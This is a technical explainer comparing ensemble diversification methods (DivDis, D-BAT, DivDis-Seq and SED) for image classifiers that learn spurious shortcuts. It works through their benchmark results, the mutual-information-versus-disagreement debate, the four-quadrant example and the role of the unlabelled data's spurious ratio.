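| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 | 49.3 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
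| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8 | 40.5 | 67.6 | 71.5 |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. Group DRO and JTT rely on exceptions that these source data lack, so Lee and colleagues expected them to fail and call the comparison naive. (The 7.0% for a single ordinary model on Waterbirds is also far below the ensemble's 34.8%. A second random seed seems unlikely to account for that, so the training set-ups may have differed.)

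On the wavy hair task, DivDis had an average accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary training. The ordinary model probably didn't rely much on high cheekbones as a shortcut, and training classifiers to differ helps little when the first one is already mostly right.

The marginal penalty raised accuracy by four to six points on four tasks and made almost no difference on the other two, a smaller benefit than the constant-head example might suggest. On Waterbirds, the gain is about the size of the variation between runs. One likely reason for the limited benefit is that the unlabelled data contained many inputs that look like source data. A head that labelled every photograph "waterbird" would mislabel landbirds over land, which the source loss penalises. The penalty should matter more when the unlabelled data consist mainly of ambiguous points.

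The results also depend on the network's starting weights. When Benoit and colleagues reran DivDis on Waterbirds, they got 81.3% accuracy on the worst group with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but 28.9% with the same network and random starting weights. Independence between the heads is evidently not enough to produce a good bird classifier if the network has to learn what birds look like from a few thousand pictures.

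In the unlabelled data for MNIST-CIFAR, whose images each stack a digit and a vehicle, the pairings were random. DivDis recognised the vehicle with over 75% accuracy, while ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The other methods caught up as Lee and colleagues replaced more of the source data with randomly paired images. The researchers also applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, to images from the source data. Both heads gave the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. This is more direct evidence than an accuracy score that the heads use different features, although it covers only a handful of images.

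### Where the shortcut has exceptions

The chest X-rays are a more realistic test, because some patients with a collapsed lung have no drain. Lee and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. For patients without a drain, the group the method is meant to help, AUC rose only slightly, from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it was almost unchanged, at 0.904 and 0.902. The unlabelled set also contained equal numbers of images with and without drains, so somebody had to know which images showed a drain to assemble it.

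On the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, where the source data do contain exceptions, DivDis loses much of its advantage. With each method tuned on worst-group accuracy, JTT beat DivDis by 86.7% to 85.6% on Waterbirds and by 81.1% to 55.0% on CelebA. This tuning requires labels for the background or other spurious feature as well as for the class. With tuning on average accuracy alone, JTT fell to 62.5% and 40.6%, while DivDis scored 81.0% and 55.0%. Lee and colleagues also found that settings of λ₁ and λ₂ that gave high accuracy on held-out source data tended to give high worst-group accuracy. This suggests that one could tune DivDis with source labels only, which would be a considerable practical advantage.

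The largest test was Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, with 455,954 labelled source images and 600,030 unlabelled ones. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the test hospital. The next best method, NoisyStudent, which trains a new model on an earlier model's predictions for the unlabelled images, reached 86.7%. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' figures from an earlier benchmark instead of rerunning the methods.

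This 90.4% and D-BAT's results on the same data set come from different set-ups. The closest match is the 88.8% that Pagliardini and colleagues report for D-BAT with the unlabelled validation images, which DivDis also used. But D-BAT used two ResNet-50 networks and chose between them with the labelled validation set. DivDis had one shared network, which Benoit and colleagues list as a DenseNet121, and its usual procedure uses 16 labels to choose a head. The 1.6-point gap is also no larger than the variation between runs, so we can't tell from these figures whether disagreement or mutual information is the better measure.

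## When two models predict opposite labels

If two classifiers give opposite labels on every unlabelled point and each predicts both labels equally often, D-BAT's penalty for the pair is the lowest possible and DivDis's is the highest. Lee and colleagues give this case as a reason not to reward disagreement, while Pagliardini and colleagues give it as a reason not to use mutual information.

### Mutual information as a function of disagreement

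When there are two labels and each classifier predicts each label half the time, the disagreement rate, d, determines the whole joint table. Both classifiers predict label 1 equally often, so the two kinds of disagreement (0 and 1, or 1 and 0) must be equally common, and each makes up d/2 of the examples. Each row sums to 1/2, which leaves (1 − d)/2 for each cell where the classifiers agree.

| | Second predicts 0 | Second predicts 1 |
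|---|---|---|
| **First predicts 0** | (1 − d)/2 | d/2 |
| **First predicts 1** | d/2 | (1 − d)/2 |

If the predictions were independent, every cell would hold 1/4. Comparing each cell with this value gives

MI = (1 − d) log₂[2(1 − d)] + d log₂(2d).

Since log₂ 2 = 1, the two factors of 2 contribute (1 − d) + d = 1, so

MI = 1 − H(d), where H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d).

H(d) is the binary entropy, which here measures the uncertainty about whether the two classifiers disagree, given that they do so with probability d. Before we know the first classifier's prediction, the second's has 1 bit of uncertainty. Once we know the first's prediction, we are uncertain only about whether the second disagrees with it, which leaves H(d) bits.

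We can also express both measures through the correlation between the predictions. Suppose we write the two labels as −1 and +1. With even marginals, each classifier's predictions have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation, ρ, is the average product of the two predictions. The product is +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree, which gives

ρ = (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d.

| Disagreement rate, d | Correlation, ρ | MI (bits) |
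|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (independent) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 (exact opposites) | −1 | 1 |

Disagreement depends on the sign of the correlation, because d = (1 − ρ)/2 rises steadily as ρ falls from 1 to −1. Mutual information depends only on its size. In terms of ρ,

MI = ½ [(1 + ρ) log₂(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)],

and changing ρ to −ρ only swaps the two terms. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a copy of a classifier from its exact opposite, or a pair that disagrees on a quarter of the points from one that disagrees on three quarters.

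The two measures put pairs in the same order as long as d is at most 0.5, because more disagreement then means less mutual information. Above 0.5, more disagreement means more mutual information, so the orders are reversed. The slope of the MI curve is log₂[d/(1 − d)], which is about −1.58 at d = 0.25 and +1.58 at d = 0.75. Minimising mutual information therefore pushes a pair towards d = 0.5 from either side, while rewarding disagreement pushes it towards d = 1. The curve is very flat near d = 0.5, and pairs that disagree on 40% or 60% of the points have only 0.03 bits of mutual information.

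### Reversed labels with soft or uneven predictions

Reversing one classifier's labels leaves the mutual information unchanged even when the marginals are uneven, although the formula 1 − H(d) requires even marginals. The reversal swaps the two columns of the joint table and that classifier's two marginal probabilities, so the sum that defines mutual information has the same four terms in a different order.

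This also holds for soft predictions. In the earlier batch of four points, two heads close to the horizontal boundary had 0.222 nats of mutual information. Swapping the second head's probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for label 1 would leave that value unchanged.

When one label is rare, two classifiers can predict opposite labels on fewer inputs. If each predicts "ill" for 10% of scans, they can disagree on at most 20% of scans. At that maximum, their mutual information is only about 0.016 bits, so disagreement and mutual information hardly conflict.

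An exact opposite of one of these classifiers would predict "ill" for 90% of scans. DivDis's marginal penalty would detect this reversal, although mutual information would not. With a prior of 10% "ill", the penalty is 0 for the original classifier and 1.76 nats for the reversed one. If the prior and the predictions are both split evenly between the labels, the penalty is 0 for both classifiers. The dispute therefore mainly concerns tasks where the two labels are about equally common, like the four-quadrant example.

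### Why opposite answers may add nothing

Lee and colleagues want each classifier to rely on different features of the input, and they point out that different answers don't guarantee this. For example, a classifier might look only at the background of a photograph and answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Swapping its two answers produces a new classifier that always disagrees with the original but still looks only at the background, and this doesn't require training a second model.

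Mutual information works well for two classifiers that always predict opposite labels. Each classifier's predictions determine the other's, so their mutual information is as high as it would be for two copies of the same classifier.

However, the reversed background classifier would label every cow on grass "camel" and get all the source labels wrong. D-BAT and DivDis both train their classifiers to fit the source data, so training would penalise it. The pairs that matter agree on the source data but give opposite answers on the unlabelled data, and they may well use different features.

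For example, suppose the unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background give opposite answers for every photograph, although they have no feature in common. A second background classifier could give the same answers as the animal classifier if it learned to detect photographs unlike the source data and reversed its answer only for those. Paired with the first background classifier, either one would give a joint table with 1/2 in each disagreement cell, so no measure computed from that table could distinguish the animal classifier from the second background classifier.

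Lee and colleagues' argument therefore shows that disagreement alone doesn't prove that two classifiers use different features, though classifiers with opposite answers may still do so.

The usefulness of a model that predicts opposite labels depends partly on which inputs it will see. In one sense, the animal classifier still adds nothing on these photographs, because reversing the background classifier's answers would give the same labels. The animal classifier becomes useful when the new photographs also include cows on grass, which the background classifier labels correctly, because reversing its answers would then make those correct answers wrong.

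### D-BAT's argument against mutual information

Pagliardini and colleagues criticise DivDis in Appendix F.7 of the expanded version of their paper. They argue that disagreement is easier to use on small batches than mutual information, and that it follows from the theory of discrepancy, whereas the choice of mutual information is ad hoc. The theory explains where D-BAT's loss comes from, but it doesn't show that the second model is the right one.

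Pagliardini and colleagues' main argument is a counterexample based on the four-quadrant task. They say that the two classifiers DivDis finds there predict opposite labels on all the unlabelled data. Mutual information would then give the pair "zero diversity", although one classifier uses x₁ and the other x₂. They conclude that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use".

To confirm this, they fixed the horizontal boundary as the first classifier and rotated the second classifier's boundary from horizontal to vertical. Every boundary in this range fits the source data perfectly. They placed the unlabelled points at random in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, and measured both quantities at each angle. For mutual information, they used Lee and colleagues' code. (The code's different scaling doesn't change the angle at which it is lowest.)

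Disagreement was greatest for the vertical boundary, which is the true one. Mutual information was lowest for the diagonal boundary, which mislabels half of the ambiguous points.

### The calculation on two unlabelled sets

We can reproduce this result by hand and see what happens when the unlabelled points also cover the other two quadrants. The two source quadrants touch at the origin, so any straight boundary that fits all the source labels must pass through the origin. Let m be the slope of the second classifier's boundary, from 0 (horizontal) to infinity (vertical).

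In the upper-right quadrant, the horizontal classifier always predicts 0, and the second classifier predicts 1 below its boundary. They therefore disagree on the share of the quadrant below that boundary, which is m/2 if the slope m is at most 1 and 1 − 1/(2m) if it is steeper. By symmetry, they disagree on the same share of the lower-left quadrant. They always agree in the two source quadrants.

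The disagreement rate equals this share if the unlabelled points lie only in the ambiguous quadrants, and half this share if they cover all four quadrants evenly. Each classifier predicts both labels equally often on either set, so MI = 1 − H(d) holds for both.

| Second boundary | d, ambiguous quadrants only | MI, ambiguous quadrants only | d, all four quadrants | MI, all four quadrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
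| Horizontal (a copy) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.125 | 0.46 |
| Diagonal (slope 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Slope 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| Vertical (true) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the ambiguous quadrants alone, the table agrees with Pagliardini and colleagues' measurements. The vertical classifier has as much mutual information with the horizontal classifier as a copy of the horizontal classifier would, and the diagonal classifier has the least. The diagonal classifier combines x₁ with x₂, the only coordinate the horizontal classifier uses. So two classifiers' predictions can be exactly independent on an unlabelled set even when both classifiers use the same feature.

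On all four quadrants, the result is the opposite. Mutual information keeps falling as the boundary rotates from horizontal to vertical, where it reaches zero. The diagonal boundary has 0.19 bits, the same as in the earlier example with eight points. Only half of the points are ambiguous here, so a boundary that fits the source data can disagree with the horizontal one on at most half of all points. Within that range, the two measures rank the candidates in the same order.

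Disagreement is greatest for the vertical boundary on both sets. The comparison slightly favours this boundary by including only boundaries that fit the source labels perfectly, whereas D-BAT has to trade that fit against disagreement.

The calculation also fixes the first classifier in advance, as D-BAT does, whereas DivDis trains both heads together. On the ambiguous quadrants alone, training both together allows many more ways to reach zero mutual information, because any two boundaries that disagree on half of the points reach it. Examples are the horizontal and diagonal boundaries, boundaries with slopes of 1/2 and 2, and the diagonal and vertical boundaries. Most of these pairs don't include the true boundary, and the mutual information is no lower for the one that does.

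When mutual information is measured over all four quadrants, two straight boundaries that fit the source data can have zero mutual information only if they disagree on every ambiguous point. Only the horizontal and vertical boundaries do this. Minimising mutual information would therefore find both features, even with neither boundary fixed in advance.

### Which set DivDis used

Pagliardini and colleagues write that they used the same setup as Lee and colleagues, although their figure caption only calls it similar. The difference matters because Lee and colleagues used all four quadrants. According to their appendix on the data sets, unlabelled points with true label 0 are spread evenly over the left half of the square, and those with true label 1 over the right half. The two labels are equally common, so a quarter of the points fall in each quadrant.

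An early version of Lee and colleagues' paper, which does not yet cite D-BAT, already defines the unlabelled set as covering all four quadrants, so they didn't add the other two in response to the criticism. The confusion may have come from a sentence in the main text, which says that the source data occupy two quadrants, "making the unlabeled points in the first and third quadrants ambiguous". A reader could easily take this to mean that all the unlabelled points are in those quadrants.

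The training results also fit the larger set much better. The mutual information between the heads fell as their boundaries moved apart. In the version of the task with added noise, Lee and colleagues report that the heads recovered both the vertical and the horizontal boundary. On the ambiguous quadrants alone, this pair of boundaries has the highest possible mutual information, so minimising it there should have moved the heads away from that pair.

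(The caption to the training curves describes the mutual information as measured on source data, which can't be right. Two heads that both fit the source labels agree on every source point, so their mutual information there would have risen towards its maximum as they learned.)

The two heads in the original example therefore give opposite labels on only about half of the unlabelled points, and their mutual information is close to zero. Pagliardini and colleagues' criticism is correct for the set they tested, but it doesn't apply to the experiment they were criticising. Nor does it justify rejecting mutual information in general, since mutual information selects the same boundary as disagreement on the larger set.

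Their counterexample still shows a real weakness, which is not limited to their measurements. Benoit and colleagues prove that with the horizontal boundary fixed, minimising mutual information gives the diagonal when the spurious ratio of the unlabelled data is 0 and the true boundary when it is 0.5, the ratios of the two sets in the table. Lee and colleagues list among their method's limitations that it implicitly assumes unlabelled data with a reasonable balance of the spurious feature. The ambiguous quadrants alone are as far from that balance as possible, because the horizontal classifier is wrong about every point in them.

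## How the unlabelled data decide which measure works

The true and spurious classifiers disagree on a share 1 − r of the unlabelled points, where r is the spurious ratio. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the two classifiers disagree on every point. Mutual information, which DivDis penalises, is lowest at a disagreement rate of 0.5 if both classifiers split their predictions evenly. Each penalty is therefore lowest for the true classifier at only one spurious ratio, 0 for D-BAT and 0.5 for DivDis. At any other ratio, the outcome depends on how strongly the source labels constrain the second classifier.

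### One training procedure for both losses

Benoit and colleagues created DivDis-Seq to compare the two losses under the same training order. It uses the DivDis loss but trains a second classifier against a fixed first one. In the four-quadrant task, both methods start from the horizontal boundary. The second boundary can be any straight line through the origin, with either label on either side, so some candidate classifiers get the source labels wrong.

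When r = 0, the unlabelled set covers only the ambiguous quadrants. To raise r, Benoit and colleagues add a strip from each source quadrant. Each strip is next to the vertical axis and is r/(1 − r) wide. At r = 0.5, the strips fill both source quadrants. Their Proposition 1 gives the second classifier for r = 0 and r = 0.5.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | Vertical (true) | Exact opposite of the horizontal classifier |
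| DivDis-Seq | Diagonal | Vertical (true) |

Between these ratios, the DivDis-Seq boundary turns steadily from diagonal to vertical. Zero mutual information requires disagreement on half of all the unlabelled points. By the earlier calculation, a boundary with a slope m of at least 1 disagrees with the horizontal one on 1 − 1/(2m) of the ambiguous points and on no others, so

(1 − r) × [1 − 1/(2m)] = 1/2, which gives m = (1 − r)/(1 − 2r).

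This matches the angle in the published proof. The last column below gives the resulting accuracy on test data spread evenly over all four quadrants. The horizontal classifier scores 50% on the same data.

| Spurious ratio, r | Disagreement of the true classifier, 1 − r | Slope that gives zero MI | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (diagonal) | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 83% |
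| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Infinite (vertical) | 100% |

In this example, mutual information improves on the first classifier even at the worst ratio, and a small error in the ratio lowers accuracy by only a few points.

### Why D-BAT overshoots

The exact opposite of the horizontal classifier predicts 1 in the upper half of the square and 0 in the lower half. It gets every source label wrong and is correct on only half of the balanced test data. Lee and colleagues feared that rewarding disagreement would produce this kind of reversed classifier.

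D-BAT could not return this classifier if fitting the source labels were a hard constraint. The vertical boundary disagrees with the horizontal one on every ambiguous point, so it would have the greatest disagreement of any boundary that fits the source labels, at every ratio below 1, including 0.5. The overshoot comes from the weighted sum that Pagliardini and colleagues used instead of this constraint, not from the disagreement rate itself.

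A hard constraint on the source labels would also help mutual information, but only for ratios above 0.5. At those ratios, every eligible boundary disagrees on fewer than half of the points, and mutual information falls as disagreement rises towards half, so the vertical boundary is again the best. Below 0.5, minimising mutual information still gives a boundary short of the vertical one. With the constraint, maximising disagreement would therefore find the true boundary for a wider range of unlabelled sets than minimising mutual information would.

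Benoit and colleagues assume in their proof that all classifiers are linear and that every predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. D-BAT's penalty is then −log 0, which is infinite, at any unlabelled point where the two classifiers agree. At r = 0.5, the vertical boundary agrees with the horizontal one on half of the points, so its penalty is infinite, while the exact opposite of the horizontal one has a penalty of zero. They conclude that D-BAT returns this opposite whatever the source loss and the penalty weight, α.

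This step needs a source loss that stays finite, such as the share of labels a classifier gets wrong. With cross-entropy, a classifier that is certain and wrong about the source labels has an infinite source loss as well. Every candidate at r = 0.5 then has an infinite total loss, so the objective can't be used to choose between them.

The same assumption makes the overshoot abrupt. If the unlabelled data include even a thin strip of source-quadrant points, every boundary except the exact opposite gets an infinite penalty, so in theory D-BAT jumps to the opposite as soon as r rises above 0. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge this jump and expect the boundary to turn gradually when the unlabelled data contain only a sample of the strip's points.

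With soft predictions, the overshoot depends on α. In the earlier calculation, a fully flexible model gave the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + αw) at an input where the first model is certain and correct. Here w is how common the input is in the unlabelled data relative to the source data. At r = 0.5, points in the source quadrants are half as common in the unlabelled data as in the source data, so w = 0.5.

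| Penalty weight, α | Probability of the correct label on source points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.29 |

The second model keeps the correct source labels if α is below 2 and reverses them if α is above 2. The penalty must be heavy for a network to gain more by disagreeing on familiar unlabelled points than it loses on the labelled examples.

DivDis can have the same conflict, but only when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.75, a classifier that fits the source labels can disagree with the spurious one on at most 25% of the unlabelled points. Zero mutual information requires disagreement on 50%, so the loss also rewards mislabelling a third of the points that resemble source data.

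### Tests on points and pictures

Benoit and colleagues first trained linear classifiers on the four-quadrant task, using 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. The classifiers could output probabilities other than 0 and 1. At ratios r of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the boundaries turned as the proposition describes. They then replaced the linear classifier with a small three-layer neural network. D-BAT found the true boundary at r = 0 but misclassified source data at 0.25 and 0.5. DivDis-Seq found the true boundary at 0.5 and did not conflict with the source labels at any of the three ratios.

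They have no proof for the original DivDis, in which neither classifier is fixed. When they trained both heads together on a balanced set, the heads learned the horizontal and vertical boundaries. Neither head learned the true boundary when trained on the ambiguous quadrants alone. Both results agree with the earlier calculation.

The image experiments used MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST/Fashion-MNIST. A share r of the unlabelled images kept the source data's pairing of digits with vehicles or garments, and the rest reversed it. At r = 0, for example, every unlabelled zero in MNIST-CIFAR appears with a truck instead of a car. The test images were balanced. The reported accuracy is that of the best classifier each method produced, which assumes that someone always picks the right one.

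D-BAT did best at r = 0 on both data sets, while DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at 0.5. At other ratios, a method's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. As r approached 1, all three fell to the level of guessing, because the digit and the vehicle matched in nearly all the unlabelled images too, leaving few ambiguous points.

These experiments deliberately used heavy penalties, with α = 5 for D-BAT and α = 50 for both versions of DivDis. At r = 0.5, a weight of 5 is well above the threshold of 2 calculated above, so the overshoot could explain much of D-BAT's loss of accuracy. But Benoit and colleagues also tried other weights on MNIST-CIFAR and chose the best one for each ratio using balanced, labelled validation images. D-BAT still did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5, and larger weights generally gave higher accuracy, so too large a weight can't be the whole explanation. A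 lighter penalty may protect the source labels but be too weak to make a real network learn a harder feature, especially when only half of the unlabelled images are ambiguous.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour from source data in which hair colour always matched gender. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent, with the variation between runs.

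| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 74.6 ± 0.6 |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.1 | 73.2 ± 0.4 |

Each method did best at the ratio the proposition predicts for it, which Benoit and colleagues take as confirmation of the proposition on a larger and more realistic data set. However, D-BAT lost only 1.8 points and DivDis-Seq only 1.3 at the ratio predicted to suit the other method. At r = 0, where D-BAT should have the advantage, the two methods were level. The table therefore supports choosing mutual information for balanced data but gives no reason to prefer disagreement for reversed data. The scores are averages over all test images, which can hide a large change in the rarer combinations of gender and hair colour.

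### D-BAT's success on balanced data

The theorem and the rotating-boundary test in Pagliardini and colleagues' paper use r = 0, the best ratio for disagreement, but most of their image experiments don't. When the unlabelled images resembled the test data, r was about 0.5 in MNIST/Fashion-MNIST and MNIST/CIFAR, because a random digit gives the right label half the time. It was also 0.5 for the background in Waterbirds, and about 0.1 for the ten random colours in Colored-MNIST.

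If the first model has learned only the spurious feature, its accuracy equals r, so its accuracy can be used to check this. With ordinary training, the first model's accuracy was within three points of the expected value on MNIST/Fashion-MNIST, MNIST/CIFAR and Colored-MNIST. On Waterbirds it was 86.0%, so the first model must have used the bird as well as the background. There, r was 0.86 when measured against what the model had actually learned. On Camelyon17, whose images have no deliberately added spurious feature, r was about 0.80 when measured the same way.

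Proposition 1 suggests that D-BAT should fail at these ratios, yet on MNIST/Fashion-MNIST and MNIST/CIFAR its second model scored well above the roughly 50% expected from a reversed digit classifier. The penalty weight, α, explains at least part of this difference. Pagliardini and colleagues never set α above 1, and on balanced data a flexible model would stop fitting the source labels only at a higher value.

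The two papers' results are also more compatible than their theory suggests. Benoit and colleagues' image experiments show only that D-BAT does better on reversed data than on balanced data, and it can still work well on balanced data. Its 73.3% on MNIST/CIFAR may be well below what it could reach at r = 0. DivDis did slightly better on a similar task with random pairings, but the training set-ups differ, so this is only weak evidence that mutual information is better at this ratio.

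The spurious ratio r is undefined for some unlabelled sets. For example, the unlabelled MNIST/CIFAR images that showed frogs and cats instead of vehicles had no correct label in the original task. These images also differed from the source data, which should have reduced the conflict with the source labels, but D-BAT gained little from them. Benoit and colleagues accept that other properties of the unlabelled data may matter and leave them to future work.

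### Adapting the loss or the data

Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of r, but they don't test the idea. The estimate could come from labelling a small sample of the unlabelled set. If the first model has learned the spurious feature, its accuracy on that sample estimates r. For a true ratio of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.05 with 100 labels and 0.125 with 16, the number Lee and colleagues use to choose a head. The ratio depends on which spurious feature the first model learned, and that can change with the network's architecture, so r has to be estimated again for each new first model.

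A mixture of the two losses would be most useful for ratios between 0 and 0.5. Mutual information favours a disagreement rate of 0.5 and D-BAT's penalty favours 1, so no mixture of them favours a rate below 0.5. At higher ratios, such as about 0.8 on Camelyon17, either loss needs the source labels or a small penalty weight to stop the second model from disagreeing too much.

Benoit and colleagues also suggest collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. This is difficult if the spurious feature is unknown, and if it is known, labelling a few exceptions might be easier. It may also be possible to adjust an existing unlabelled set by adding source inputs without their labels. The spurious classifier is right on all the source inputs, so adding them raises the ratio. If they make up a share s of the combined set, the new ratio is r(1 − s) + s. A set of purely ambiguous points becomes balanced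 when source inputs make up half of the combined set. The strips in the four-quadrant experiment raised r in the same way.

For D-BAT, one would instead lower the ratio by removing unlabelled inputs that resemble source data. Mishra and Liu's method gives less weight to disagreement on such inputs rather than removing them. Removal doesn't require an estimate of r, because removing every familiar input from the four-quadrant set leaves r = 0 whatever the starting ratio. Adding source inputs for DivDis does, since the right number depends on that ratio. But inputs can look new for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature. Images from a new hospital may all differ slightly in colour, for example, even though the first model classifies most of them correctly. Removing the inputs that look familiar would then leave r well above 0.

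Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without unlabelled data altogether (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data). Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's penalty to the labelled training examples and concentrates it on the ones that the models find hard. The weight of each example is

(loss on the example) / (average loss in the batch)²,

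where the loss is for the models' averaged output. Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an example with twice the average loss has a weight of 1. Once the average has fallen to 0.5, an example with twice the average loss has a weight of 4. The penalty therefore stays light until the models have learned enough for their errors to be informative. To save computation, SED compares only one random pair of models on each batch.

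Rubinstein and colleagues tested SED on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training images. They trained only the last two layers of a pre-trained network. The table gives each method's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Every method except the single model averages the outputs of five models.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
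| Single model | 44.7% |
| Independent models with varied training settings | 46.5% |
| DivDis | 41.8% |
| D-BAT | 45.2% |
| SED | 48.7% |

SED did better than D-BAT and DivDis even though they had the advantage of using unlabelled images from ImageNet-R itself. When Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best single model from each group of five instead of averaging all five, SED only matched the strongest of the simpler methods. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging varied models, and there is little sign that SED found one much better classifier. D-BAT and DivDis were also reimplemented to train all the models together on fixed image features, which may not suit D-BAT.

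SED also doesn't solve the problem of a shortcut that fits every source label. In the MNIST-CIFAR source data, no image shows a zero with a truck, so none of the hard examples can separate the digit from the vehicle. The hard examples may just be blurred or mislabelled images, which don't help identify the spurious feature. Rubinstein and colleagues note that they have no theory of when SED should help.

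With a heavy enough penalty, SED pushes disagreement too far, much as D-BAT does in the four-quadrant task. Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement among the five models to detect unusual images. In the version that best detected corrupted images, the five models gave each ordinary validation image an average of 5.00 different labels, the maximum possible. Its accuracy on those images was 1.0%, compared with 85.4% for a single model.

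## Turning each measure into a training loss

D-BAT and DivDis both minimise surrogate losses, which are smooth substitutes computed from predicted probabilities instead of chosen labels. A surrogate can reach its minimum even when the classifiers' chosen labels could differ more.

### Two models that answer 50/50

Suppose two heads in DivDis give each of two labels a probability of 0.5 on every unlabelled input. Every cell of the joint table is then 0.25, which equals the product of the marginals, so the mutual information is zero. This is the best possible score, although neither head favours a label on any input. The marginal penalty doesn't prevent this when the prior is even, because it depends only on each head's average prediction, which is also 50/50.

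D-BAT's penalty for the same pair is 0.69 on every input. It falls to 0.20 if one model gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, and rises to 1.71 if both give it 0.9. The penalty is therefore lower when the models confidently disagree than when they are undecided.

Two heads can reduce the DivDis loss to almost zero by becoming less confident, without changing any of their predicted labels. Suppose both heads give label 1 a probability of 0.51 on the same half of the inputs and 0.49 on the other half. Their predicted labels are identical, so the mutual information between those labels is 0.69 nats, the maximum. The mutual information between their soft predictions, which DivDis minimises, is less than a ten-millionth of a nat.

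The source loss prevents this on familiar inputs, because it rewards confident correct answers there, but it has no direct effect on ambiguous ones. In the four-quadrant task, suppose both heads are certain and correct in the source quadrants and answer 50/50 in the other two. If the unlabelled points cover only the ambiguous quadrants, all three parts of the DivDis loss are at their minimum. If they cover all four quadrants evenly, the mutual information is 0.13 nats, compared with zero when one head uses the horizontal boundary and the other uses the vertical one. Because the heads always agree in the source quadrants, they have to give opposite answers elsewhere to bring the overall correlation to zero. This is another reason DivDis needs familiar inputs in the unlabelled set.

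A 50/50 prediction may fairly describe what the source data show about an ambiguous input, but it doesn't help find a second classifier. Lee and colleagues usually choose to label the inputs where the heads' probabilities differ most, and the probabilities don't differ when both heads output 50/50.

### The gradients

The slope of a loss determines how strongly it changes a prediction. With two labels, we can describe a model's prediction by its log-odds, ln[q/(1 − q)], where q is the probability it gives to label 1. Let p be the probability that the first model gives to label 1 on the same input. The slope of D-BAT's penalty with respect to the second model's log-odds is

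(2p − 1) q(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

If the first model gives both labels equal probability (p = 0.5), the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second model predicts. The slope is therefore zero, and the second model learns nothing from that input. If the first model gives label 1 a probability of 1, the slope is q. This is close to 1 when the second model also gives label 1 a high probability, so the correction is as strong as the one ordinary training applies to a confident mistake.

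For mutual information with even marginals, the corresponding slope is

(2p − 1) q(1 − q) ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)],

where ρ is the correlation between labels drawn independently from the two models' soft predictions, measured over the whole batch. (Both slopes are for one point's contribution, before dividing by the batch size.) The table applies these formulas to two copies of one classifier that favours each label on half of the points.

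| Probability of the favoured label | D-BAT penalty | D-BAT slope | MI (nats) | MI slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 3.92 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 6.22 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.006 |

D-BAT's penalty grows without limit as both models become certain of the same label, while mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats. Its slope is greatest when the heads are about 90% confident and almost disappears when they are nearly certain, so two heads that are already certain of the same answers are hard to separate. Increasing λ₁ scales every slope equally, so it doesn't change this pattern. DivDis applies the mutual information term from the first training step, so the term can affect the heads before they become too confident.

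D-BAT's penalty has no upper limit, which is a drawback when both models are confident in the same correct label. Networks are often nearly certain about familiar inputs, including those they classify correctly. If the first model is certain and the second gives the same correct label a probability of 0.999, the penalty is 6.9, ten times the penalty for a 50/50 answer. A few such inputs can account for much of the average, which is another reason D-BAT needs a small α when the unlabelled data resemble the source data. If the first model is only 90% confident, the penalty can't exceed 2.30, however certain the second model is.

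D-BAT's loss always pushes the second model away from the label the first model favours on each input. With mutual information, the direction of the push depends on the sign of ρ for the whole batch, so the same input can push the heads apart in one batch and together in another.

### Estimating each measure from a batch

D-BAT's penalty averages a separate term for each unlabelled point, so the penalty and its gradient on a random batch are unbiased estimates of their values on the whole set. Smaller batches make these estimates noisier.

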